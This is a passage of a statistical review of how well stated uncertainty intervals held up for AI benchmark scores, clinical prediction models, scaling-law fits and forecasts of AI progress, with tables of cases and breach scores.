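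Audits of the exam have found error rates of about that size. The Decoder's *29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that the research company FutureHouse put the rate at 29% for chemistry and biology. FutureHouse's 95% interval was ±3.7 points. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later checked a health-focused subset and found 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the audits may therefore come from the rule for counting an error, which FutureHouse's interval did not account for.

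*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest revision. It passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong. If the models gained only on those items, between a sixth and a third of the exam had a serious fault, which is in line with the smaller audits. With 2,500 questions, a 95% interval extends at most two points either way, so the revised scores are far outside it. The gains may be somewhat too large, because the team works for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and used AI models' answers to help find suspect items, though human experts made the final decisions.

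In coding benchmarks, hidden tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI picked the 138 for their difficulty. If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

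It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but a model that failed every broken task could score only about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. These faults raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so it is unclear whether scores are too high or too low overall.

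Phan and colleagues note that models already score above 90% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. At that level, even a small share of errors in the answer key matters. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions and models get no credit for them, those questions make up 30% of the recorded mistakes of a model that scores 90%. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 97%.

Corrections in *TheoPhysEval* raised GPT-6 Astra's already high score. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The model's answer was right in every such case. The paper doesn't give the number of corrections, but three would have raised the score from 92% to 98%, just above the Wilson interval of 81% to 97% around the lower score. The final score is also uncertain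 because each agent was run only once and two prompts had unclear conventions.

In most of these checks, researchers examined answers marked wrong more closely than answers marked right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed an exam question only if at most one model gave the keyed answer. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one exam and none in two others. This method can't find a wrong key that most models agree with, so its corrections nearly always raise scores. The bias should be small in *TheoPhysEval*, where the answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to match by accident. It could be larger on multiple-choice tests, and an auditor can measure it by also checking a random sample of the answers marked right.

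### From the test to the hospital

Putting a model into real use can change the pool of cases it is scored on more than a new test does. Epic, which supplies hospital record-keeping software, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers measure such models by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

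Epic reported a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies with a total of 922,754 patients and got 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Epic gave no point estimate, so we use the middle of its interval, 0.795, which gives a z_old of −8.1 and a z_both of −4.7.

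Accuracy also varied between hospitals. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which corresponds to a Birge ratio of about 18 if the index is I². *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so some hospitals did get the accuracy Epic had reported. Even the pooled interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes only the average hospital and would be far too narrow as a forecast for the next one.

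Another Epic tool, which predicts unplanned readmissions, came closer to its reported score in outside studies. Epic reported 0.73, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.74 from one site, and five outside studies gave a pooled value of 0.70. The pooled value falls below the interval, but z_both is only about −1.9 and the loss of accuracy was small.

Epic has since replaced the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 across 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. Accuracy still varied widely between institutions, and many of the alerts were false alarms.

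### What developers could have stated in advance

Epic could have given a range for the AUROC at the next hospital. With three sites, a 95% prediction interval for a fourth extends 4.97 standard deviations either way, because three values are too few to estimate well how much hospitals differ. If the AUROCs at the three sites had a standard deviation of 0.03, the range would have been 0.795 ± 0.15, which includes the later pooled value of 0.65. Buyers could also have seen from a range that wide that they needed to test the model on their own patients.

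A developer can audit a sample of an answer key and publish an upper limit on the key's error rate. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new variants of competition mathematics problems, had experts check 220 items, and all passed. When a check of n independent items finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For the 209 generated variants, this gives 1.4%. Variants of the same original problem may share a mistake, so *VeRA* also counts each of the 149 problem families once, which raises the limit to 2.0%. A developer could then add two percentage points to the upper end of a score's interval to allow for correct answers marked wrong.

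The effect of the choice of questions is harder to quantify, but ImageNet's creators could have built several test sets under slightly different rules and published the spread of scores. Scores on the three versions that Recht and colleagues made have a standard deviation of 7 points, about 40 times the standard error of PNASNet's score. Three versions are too few for a precise figure, and one deliberately used the clearest photographs. Even so, readers could have seen from the spread that sampling error was a minor part of the uncertainty.

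Nobody can reliably estimate contamination before a model is trained, but a benchmark developer can hold back part of the original question pool, as Kaggle does, and report the score on that part beside the public score. If the public score is higher by more than chance would explain, the difference estimates how much exposure and tuning have inflated it.

In the table of cases, z means z_both when the later result has a known error and z_old otherwise. The 34 Kaggle competitions include every accuracy competition with at least 1,000 submissions. The other cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a breach rate.

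| Case | First result | Later result | Original 95% interval | z | Breach? | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 82.5% to 83.2% | −22 | Yes | New photographs |
| Best model on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 98.1% to 98.6% | −6.0 | Yes | New images |
| 34 Kaggle accuracy competitions | Public scores | Average gap within about 2 points in 29 | – | – | Not scored | New draw, usually from the same pool |
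| Allstate competition, top tenth | About 55% | About 1 point lower | ±0.4 points | About −4 | Yes | New draw, after selection on the public score |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 6.2 points from remembered tasks | None | – | – | Not retested | – |
| Eight models, Humanity's Last Exam | Original scores | 7 to 10 points higher | At most ±2 points | +7 or more | Yes | Questions and answers repaired |
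| FutureHouse's error rate for the same exam | 29% | 18% | 25.3% to 32.7% | −5.8 | Yes | Questions checked and counting rule |
| GPT-6 Astra, *TheoPhysEval* | Not published | 98% | – | – | Undecided | Answer key corrected |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 | −4.7 | Yes | Hospitals |
| Epic readmission model | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 to 0.74 | About −1.9 | Yes | Hospitals |

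## Scaling-law fits and extrapolations

Developers use scaling laws to choose the size of a large model and predict how well it will do before training it, because large training runs cost too much to try several ways.

### The formula and its three uncertainties

The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Researchers choose N and D for each small run, measure L, and fit the other five numbers. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data.

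With the five numbers in hand, a developer can put in the N and D of a planned run and read off its loss. The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed budget of computing power C, which is about 6ND arithmetic operations. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best model size grows as C^a, where

a = β/(α + β)

If a is 0.5, ten times the computing power calls for 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. The formula contains no dates, so predicting a particular year's models also requires a forecast of computing power.

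An error bar on a scaling law may refer to the parameters, to the predicted curve or to a new run, and these can differ enormously. Parameters can be very uncertain while the curve is not, because their errors offset one another. Raising B and β together, for example, barely changes the predicted loss near the data. A new run then scatters around the curve, even if the curve is exactly right. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the fitted parameters, J lists how much the prediction changes with each parameter, and s is the standard deviation of single runs around the curve, then

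u_curve = √(JᵀΣJ)

u_run = √(JᵀΣJ + s²)

More small runs shrink the part of the uncertainty that comes from Σ but not s. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reused a published set of language-model runs in which 18 combinations of model size and data had repeats. The repeats usually differed by about 0.03 in loss, but in three combinations they differed by 0.17 to 0.36.

### Hoffmann's narrow interval

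In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws that first guided the training of large language models. Their formula had no floor E and let size and data interact:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Their estimate of a was 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step. At 0.73, ten times the computing power calls for 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

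In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a should be about 0.5. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed larger models that had used similar computing power.

Hoffmann's team estimated a in three ways, one of which was to fit the full loss formula. That fit gave an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, left out five outliers and fitted the formula again. Their standard error for a was 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or roughly 50 times the width that Hoffmann's team had reported. Standard errors shrink with the square root of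 the number of runs, so the reported width would have taken about 50² × 240 = 600,000 runs. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. (The ratio is closer to 46 before rounding, which gives about 510,000 runs and changes nothing.)

| Parameter | Hoffmann | Besiroglu (standard error) | Gap in the new standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 4.1 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) | 0.6 |
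| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) | 1.3 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 4.0 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.018) | 3.3 |

One of Hoffmann's lead authors later explained why the interval was so narrow. The team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser, the program that searches for the best parameters, stop too early. They had computed the interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs. Each refit also stopped close to its starting point, so the refits hardly differed.

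The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, a separate error that raises the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens.

An interval widened by the missing factor of 50 and centred on the old estimate would have run from about 0.43 to 0.48. It would still have missed 0.513, because the early stopping had moved the estimate as well as shrinking its error bar. An auditor could have seen that something was wrong without refitting anything, by comparing the three methods in Hoffmann's paper. The fitted formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio the team used.

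The two sets of parameters give nearly the same loss within the range of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both give 2.53, although one value of B is five times the other. For Chinchilla, which is larger than any of the recovered runs, the old parameters give 1.92 and the new ones 1.97. A good fit to the small runs is therefore weak evidence for the value of any single parameter.

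Other researchers had used the faulty parameters for two years. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that used them to examine the cost of running models, carbon emissions and the supply of training data. They also list work by their own organisation, Epoch AI, including an upper limit on the computing power needed for models that could replace human researchers.

Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, reported that Besiroglu's team had misread the chart's vertical axis in its replication, so its model sizes were off by about 10%. Refitting with the post's sizes left the exponents almost unchanged, at 0.33 and 0.37, and gave *a* as about 0.53.

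The correction looks doubtful. It assumes that a dashed line on the chart marks exactly 40 billion parameters. After the replicators replied, the blogger checked a second chart and put the line at 39.55 billion. The replicators' positions for 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion are evenly spaced, and on that scale the line also falls at 39.55 billion. Their axis was probably right, apart from a discrepancy of about 1% at the line.

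Few scaling laws have been checked as closely as Hoffmann's. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Besiroglu's team could check Hoffmann's fit only because the chart's file stored the exact coordinates of every data point.

### Five intervals for one model size

Porian and colleagues investigated why Kaplan and Hoffmann had disagreed. They trained small models in a set-up close to Kaplan's, then changed it in steps until the results matched Hoffmann's. After each step, they estimated the best model size for the amount of compute used to train Chinchilla.

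| Training set-up | a | Best size, in billions of parameters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 3,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 787 | 630 to 916 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 | 249 to 355 |
| Also lowering the learning rate during each run | 0.571 | 183 | 152 to 240 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.497 | 77 | 70 to 86 |

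The learning rate is the size of the adjustments to a model at each training step, and the warm-up is the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. None of the five intervals overlap. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 183 billion and 77 billion gives a z_both of −7.9. Each interval accounts for noise in the measured losses but not for the choice of training set-up, which changed the estimate far more.

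Most of the 2.4-fold difference between the two estimates comes from the distance of the extrapolation. The largest small runs used about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and Chinchilla used 23,000 times as many. Over that distance, the difference between exponents of 0.571 and 0.497 multiplies the predicted model size by 23,000^0.074, or about 2.1.

The tuned result is the most believable of the five. It agrees with Hoffmann's exponent and comes close to Chinchilla's size, and Porian and colleagues explained why the untuned set-ups went wrong. Kaplan's long warm-up forced small models to train on more text than they otherwise needed. Once the budget was large enough to get past the warm-up, the best amount of text grew slowly and the best model size grew fast, which raised the exponent a. Fixing the warm-up and tuning the optimiser reduced loss substantially for small models but only slightly for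 larger ones.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict part of this in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where they found that the method of counting parameters made little difference. But they judged each law mainly by how well it predicted loss, which can be nearly the same for models of very different sizes. At Chinchilla's computing budget, Besiroglu's fit predicts a loss of 1.974 for a model with 77 billion parameters and 1.982 for one with 183 billion, a difference of less than half a percent. A developer who trusted the wrong interval would get nearly the same loss, but from a model more than twice as large and correspondingly expensive to run.

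### Errors that grow with distance

Sampling error remains even when the formula is correct and the tuning is careful, and extrapolation magnifies it. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that an error in the exponent affects the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. If the exponent on computing power is wrong by 0.01, the predicted excess loss (the part above E) is wrong by about 2% at ten times the computing power of the largest run used in the fit, and by about 7% at a thousand times. Uncertainty in E adds further error to the predicted total loss.

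In the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, the main problem was estimating E. They fitted several independent laws, each to 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged further out, where the predicted loss approaches the estimate of E, because those estimates varied widely. Small models barely constrain E, since their losses are still far above it.

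Whether two designs share one E or have separate ones can reverse a comparison between them. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of the normalisation layers in a language model, which keep its internal signals at a steady scale. The design that did worse in the tested range appeared to win at larger sizes if each design had its own E, but never caught up if they shared one. The data did not settle which assumption was right, so they relied more on the comparison near the tested range.

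Of the factors varied, tuning mattered most. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, no usable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poorly tuned small runs therefore have a systematic error that shrinks as models grow. This error bends the fitted curve, and resampling the same runs can't reveal it.

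### Too narrow a range of data-to-size ratios

Many developers train all their small models with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this is a poor way to fit the loss formula. If every run has D = kN, and α and β are equal, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

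The runs then determine only the sum A + B/k^α, so any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well. The law may still predict results for bigger models at the same ratio, but it can't predict them at other ratios. Choosing the best model size for a fixed budget requires those predictions, because changing the size changes the ratio.

In practice α and β differ slightly, so the fit returns values for A and B, but with very wide intervals. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a planned set of runs covers a wide enough spread of ratios. They could apply it to 24 published sets, and 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. Hoffmann's set passed. Most of the 13 failed by a factor of less than four, which Kricheli and colleagues describe as a weakly determined split between size and data, not an unusable fit.

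They also trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data. On runs held out from both fits, the typical error in loss was 0.237 for the first design and 0.156 for the second. The first design fitted its own training runs better, so choosing a design by how well it fitted those runs would have selected the one with the larger held-out error.

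On text from Wikipedia, the two designs implied values of a of 0.36 and 0.68. With ten times the computing power, the first value means using a model 2.3 times as large, and the second means using one 4.8 times as large. Neither value is very reliable, because the fit that gave 0.68 also put E at zero, the lowest value it could take.

The advantage of grid-like designs did not appear in other people's runs. Kricheli and colleagues compared equal-sized subsets of each kind in ten public releases, some with much larger models, and the grid-like subsets did better 50% of the time. None of those subsets had just one ratio, so the argument about single ratios still stands. An auditor should distrust claims about the separate effects of size and data if they come from a single-ratio fit, but has less reason to reject a fit just because its ratios are somewhat bunched.

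### An interval for a run nobody has trained

Papers commonly draw an uncertainty band by refitting the formula to random resamples of the small runs and plotting the spread of the predictions. Bryant and Liu point out that this band leaves out error from using the wrong formula and the random variation of a new run.

They propose conformal prediction, which builds the interval from errors that the formula has already made. Bryant and Liu adapt it to extrapolation as follows:

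1. Sort the small runs by the quantity to extrapolate, such as computing power.
2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40% of the runs.
3. Predict the loss of every run above that cut.
4. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss.
5. Move the cut up by five percentage points and repeat, with the last fit using the lowest 85%.
6. Sort all the errors and find the values that leave 5% in each tail.
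7. Fit the formula to all the runs, predict the loss of the new run, and shift the prediction by those two values to get a 90% interval.

Suppose this produces 99 errors. The 5th smallest is −0.01, meaning the formula predicted 1% too low, and the 95th is +0.04. If the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for the new run, the interval runs from 2.00 × e^(−0.04) = 1.92 to 2.00 × e^(0.01) = 2.02. It extends further below 2.00 than above because the formula usually predicted too high. The method doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed, but a 90% interval needs at least 19 of them. With fewer, even the smallest and largest errors aren't extreme enough to set the ends of the interval.

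The 90% figure assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the old ones. With 99 old errors, the new one has 100 possible positions, five of which are above the 95th old error. This holds regardless of the size of the errors or the shape of their distribution.

This assumption is less plausible for extrapolation, because errors grow with distance and the new run lies further out than any run in the ranking. Moving the cut helps because every recorded error comes from a real extrapolation, but those extrapolations all stay within the range of the small runs. Porian's runs span a factor of about 2,000 in computing power, so no cut through them can reproduce an extrapolation by a factor of 23,000 beyond the largest run. At that distance, a conformal interval is likely to be too narrow, and the method doesn't show by how much.

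The errors also overlap, because the procedure can count the same run more than once. Applied to the 245 runs recovered from Hoffmann's chart, it would record about 920 errors from only 147 different runs, counting the runs that used the most compute up to ten times each. An auditor can record how far each prediction extrapolated, as a multiple of the compute of the fitted runs, and accept the stated coverage only up to the longest distance among the recorded errors.

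### How well loss predictions have done

Some long extrapolations of loss have worked. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, fitted a version of the loss formula to five small runs. The fitted law accurately predicted the loss of two much larger models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. The five runs together used about 300 times less computing power than the larger models. Fitting four parameters to five runs leaves almost no information for estimating an error bar, so the result supports the formula but not any interval around it.

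Bryant and Liu tested several formulas on five published sets of language-model runs, holding out the tenth of each set that used the most compute. The usual formula's predictions of loss were typically off by 2% to 10%. Their new formula, which accounts for repeated data and for models too large for their data, was off by 0.5% to 6%.

These percentages make the predictions look better than they are, because most of the loss is the floor E, which no model can remove. With Besiroglu's parameters, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which only 0.16 is above the floor. A 2% error in the total is 0.04, a quarter of the part that training can still reduce. Changing the loss by that much would take roughly four times as much computing power, or a quarter as much.

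### From loss to task scores

Customers care about what a model can do, and loss is an indirect guide to that. Gadre and colleagues linked the two with a second formula:

average error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here the average error is the share of wrong answers across a group of tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted. A developer first predicts the loss from the model's size and the amount of training data, then puts it into this formula. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the prediction was within one percentage point of the actual average error over 17 tasks and took 20 times less computing power than training the model. The factor for predicting loss was 300, which suggests how much harder task scores are to predict.

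Two choices by Gadre and colleagues made the task prediction easier. They averaged over tasks, which lets errors in different directions cancel, and they found single tasks harder to predict. They also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which a small model scored at least ten points above chance. This excludes tasks that small models can't do at all, where a large model is most likely to surprise its developers.

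Scaling laws have often predicted performance on single tasks poorly. Lourie and colleagues report that an earlier study, which Lourie led in 2025, found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On the others, scores may jump suddenly, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. Some of this irregularity comes from the scoring rule, because giving credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady progress. A finer measure smooths some of the irregular curves, but not all.

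More hopefully, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in their 2026 paper. The result is compatible with the 39%, because when two designs share their training data, the one with the lower loss is probably the better model even if nobody can predict its score on a given task. If the data differ, the link between loss and ability no longer holds, so a law fitted on one data set is a poor basis for predicting task scores on another.

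Papers rarely state intervals for predicted task scores, but Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) give two that can be checked in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They fitted scaling laws for CLIP and MaMMUT, two methods of training models to match images with text, and predicted ImageNet accuracy at a larger scale. For CLIP, the 95% interval was 78.8% to 80.4%, and the measured accuracy was 79.2%. For MaMMUT, the interval was 81.5% to 82.6%, and the measured accuracy was 80.3%, about 6.7 stated standard errors below the prediction. The paper reports the predictions and outcomes together, so neither prediction was strictly a forecast.

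The authors attribute the miss to repeated data. Their predictions were made on the assumption that each image appears once or a few times, but the large models were trained on each image about nine times. Repetition may explain part of the miss, but the CLIP model was trained on its images just as often and scored only 0.4 points below its prediction.

The choice of formula matters at least as much. Nezhurina and colleagues also predicted MaMMUT's accuracy from the number of training images instead of from computing power. At the same computing budget, that fit gave an interval of 79.5% to 80.4%, which contains the measured value and doesn't overlap the interval from the computing-power fit. Both intervals reflect only uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Reporting the whole span from 79.5% to 82.6% would have given readers a fairer idea of what was known.

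In the table, z is z_old, except for the best model size, where it is z_both on a logarithmic scale. The cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a breach rate.

| Case | First result | Later result | Original interval | z | Breach? | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's a, from the full formula | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.454 to 0.455 (80%) | About +150 | Yes | Fitting fault removed; about half the same runs |
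| Besiroglu's a | 0.513 | About 0.53 | 0.477 to 0.548 (95%) | +0.9 | No | Disputed re-reading of the chart |
| Best size for Chinchilla's budget | 183 billion | 77 billion | 152 to 240 billion (95%) | −7.9 | Yes | Optimiser tuning and learning-rate schedule |
| a from Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.68 | – | – | Not scored | Range of data-to-size ratios |
| Loss of two larger models | Predicted from 300 times less computing power | Close to prediction | – | – | Not scored | Scale |
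| Average error over 17 tasks | Predicted from 20 times less computing power | Within 1 point | – | – | Not scored | Scale |
| CLIP, ImageNet accuracy | 79.6% | 79.2% | 78.8% to 80.4% (95%) | −1.0 | No | Scale and repeated images |
| MaMMUT, predicted from computing power | 82.0% | 80.3% | 81.5% to 82.6% (95%) | −6.7 | Yes | Scale and repeated images |
| MaMMUT, predicted from number of images | 79.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% to 80.4% (95%) | +1.6 | No | Scale and repeated images |

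## Forecasts of AI capabilities

A forecast of what AI systems will do by a given date, unlike a scaling law, has to account for how much developers will spend, which methods they will find and when they will publish.

The simplest way to score such a forecast is to find the outcome's percentile in the forecaster's distribution. Over many independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one outcome in ten falls outside the range from the 5th to the 95th. If a forecaster gives only a median, an auditor can check whether the forecasts lean towards fast or slow progress, but can't check their coverage.

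### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Place in the forecast distribution |
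|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% | Far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | In the tail, but plausible |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | In the tail, but plausible |

These are all four of the contest's benchmarks, so nobody picked them for their results. Two were clear misses, and both were too low.

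Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit alone had kept the MMLU result outside Lifland's own 90% range. The limit probably made no difference on MATH, since Lifland was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above the 95th percentile with a freer choice of distribution. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a separate MATH forecast with no limit on its shape. They put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

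The MATH forecast of 12.7% was far too low because Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%, was released on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The forecasters had allowed for steady progress, but they needed a distribution with two parts, one for little change and one for a jump. They could have found a precedent in LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

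Steinhardt joined the second round, publishing forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the MATH result at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result but again missed the MMLU result. Its median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

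The best MATH score allowed under the forecast's rules in June 2023 was 69.6%. The same research had produced a score about ten points higher, but Steinhardt disqualified it because the method used training data that the rules didn't allow. An auditor who takes the highest published score as the outcome would be evaluating a different forecast from the one that was made.

### Superforecasters and specialists

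In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, made two rounds of forecasts. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. The record passed that level in 2023, so the range had already failed a year early. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to a failure to foresee Minerva, and adds that some participants may have run out of time.

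In the second round, when everyone could know about Minerva, the specialists' median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Steinhardt checked the second-round ranges against Metaculus's forecast from August 2023. Metaculus gave a 15% chance that MATH would end above the specialists' 95th percentile and a 25% chance that it would end above the superforecasters'. For MMLU the chances were 30% and 50%. All four should have been near 5%, the chance that a 95th percentile leaves for a higher result. This is an early warning that the ranges may have been too narrow, but it doesn't count as a breach because it compares one forecast with another.

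The institute published its own accuracy review in 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

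If these are probabilities of progress at least as great as what occurred, the superforecasters expected 0.4 of the four events to happen on average and the specialists expected 1.0, but all four happened. The specialists did better on every row, though they were still too cautious. The olympiad result is the most striking, but it is weak evidence alone, because among ten independent events that each have a 2.3% chance, at least one happens 21% of the time.

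The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. Many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, so its main use for now is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

Surveys of AI researchers by the organisation AI Impacts can't be scored either, at least on their best-known question, which is when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 shows that the answers are unstable, but no outcome has contradicted any of them. The wording of the question affects the answers even more than the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about the full automation of all occupations, which ought to follow fairly soon after machines can do every task, the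 median was 2116.

### A survey whose benchmark medians held up

Forecasters did much better at predicting the scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most recruited through a newsletter and social media.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
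| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |

Of the five median forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Four of the five results were above their median forecasts. If each result were equally likely to land on either side, four or more would be above 19% of the time.

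OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which helped the forecasters who answered later. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The respondents also already expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so their success is weak evidence of how well other groups would have done.

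The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may have been due more to faults in the test than to the models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But if no honest solution could pass the tasks that OpenAI's later audit found faulty, models could not have scored 88% without memorised answers or lucky guesses.

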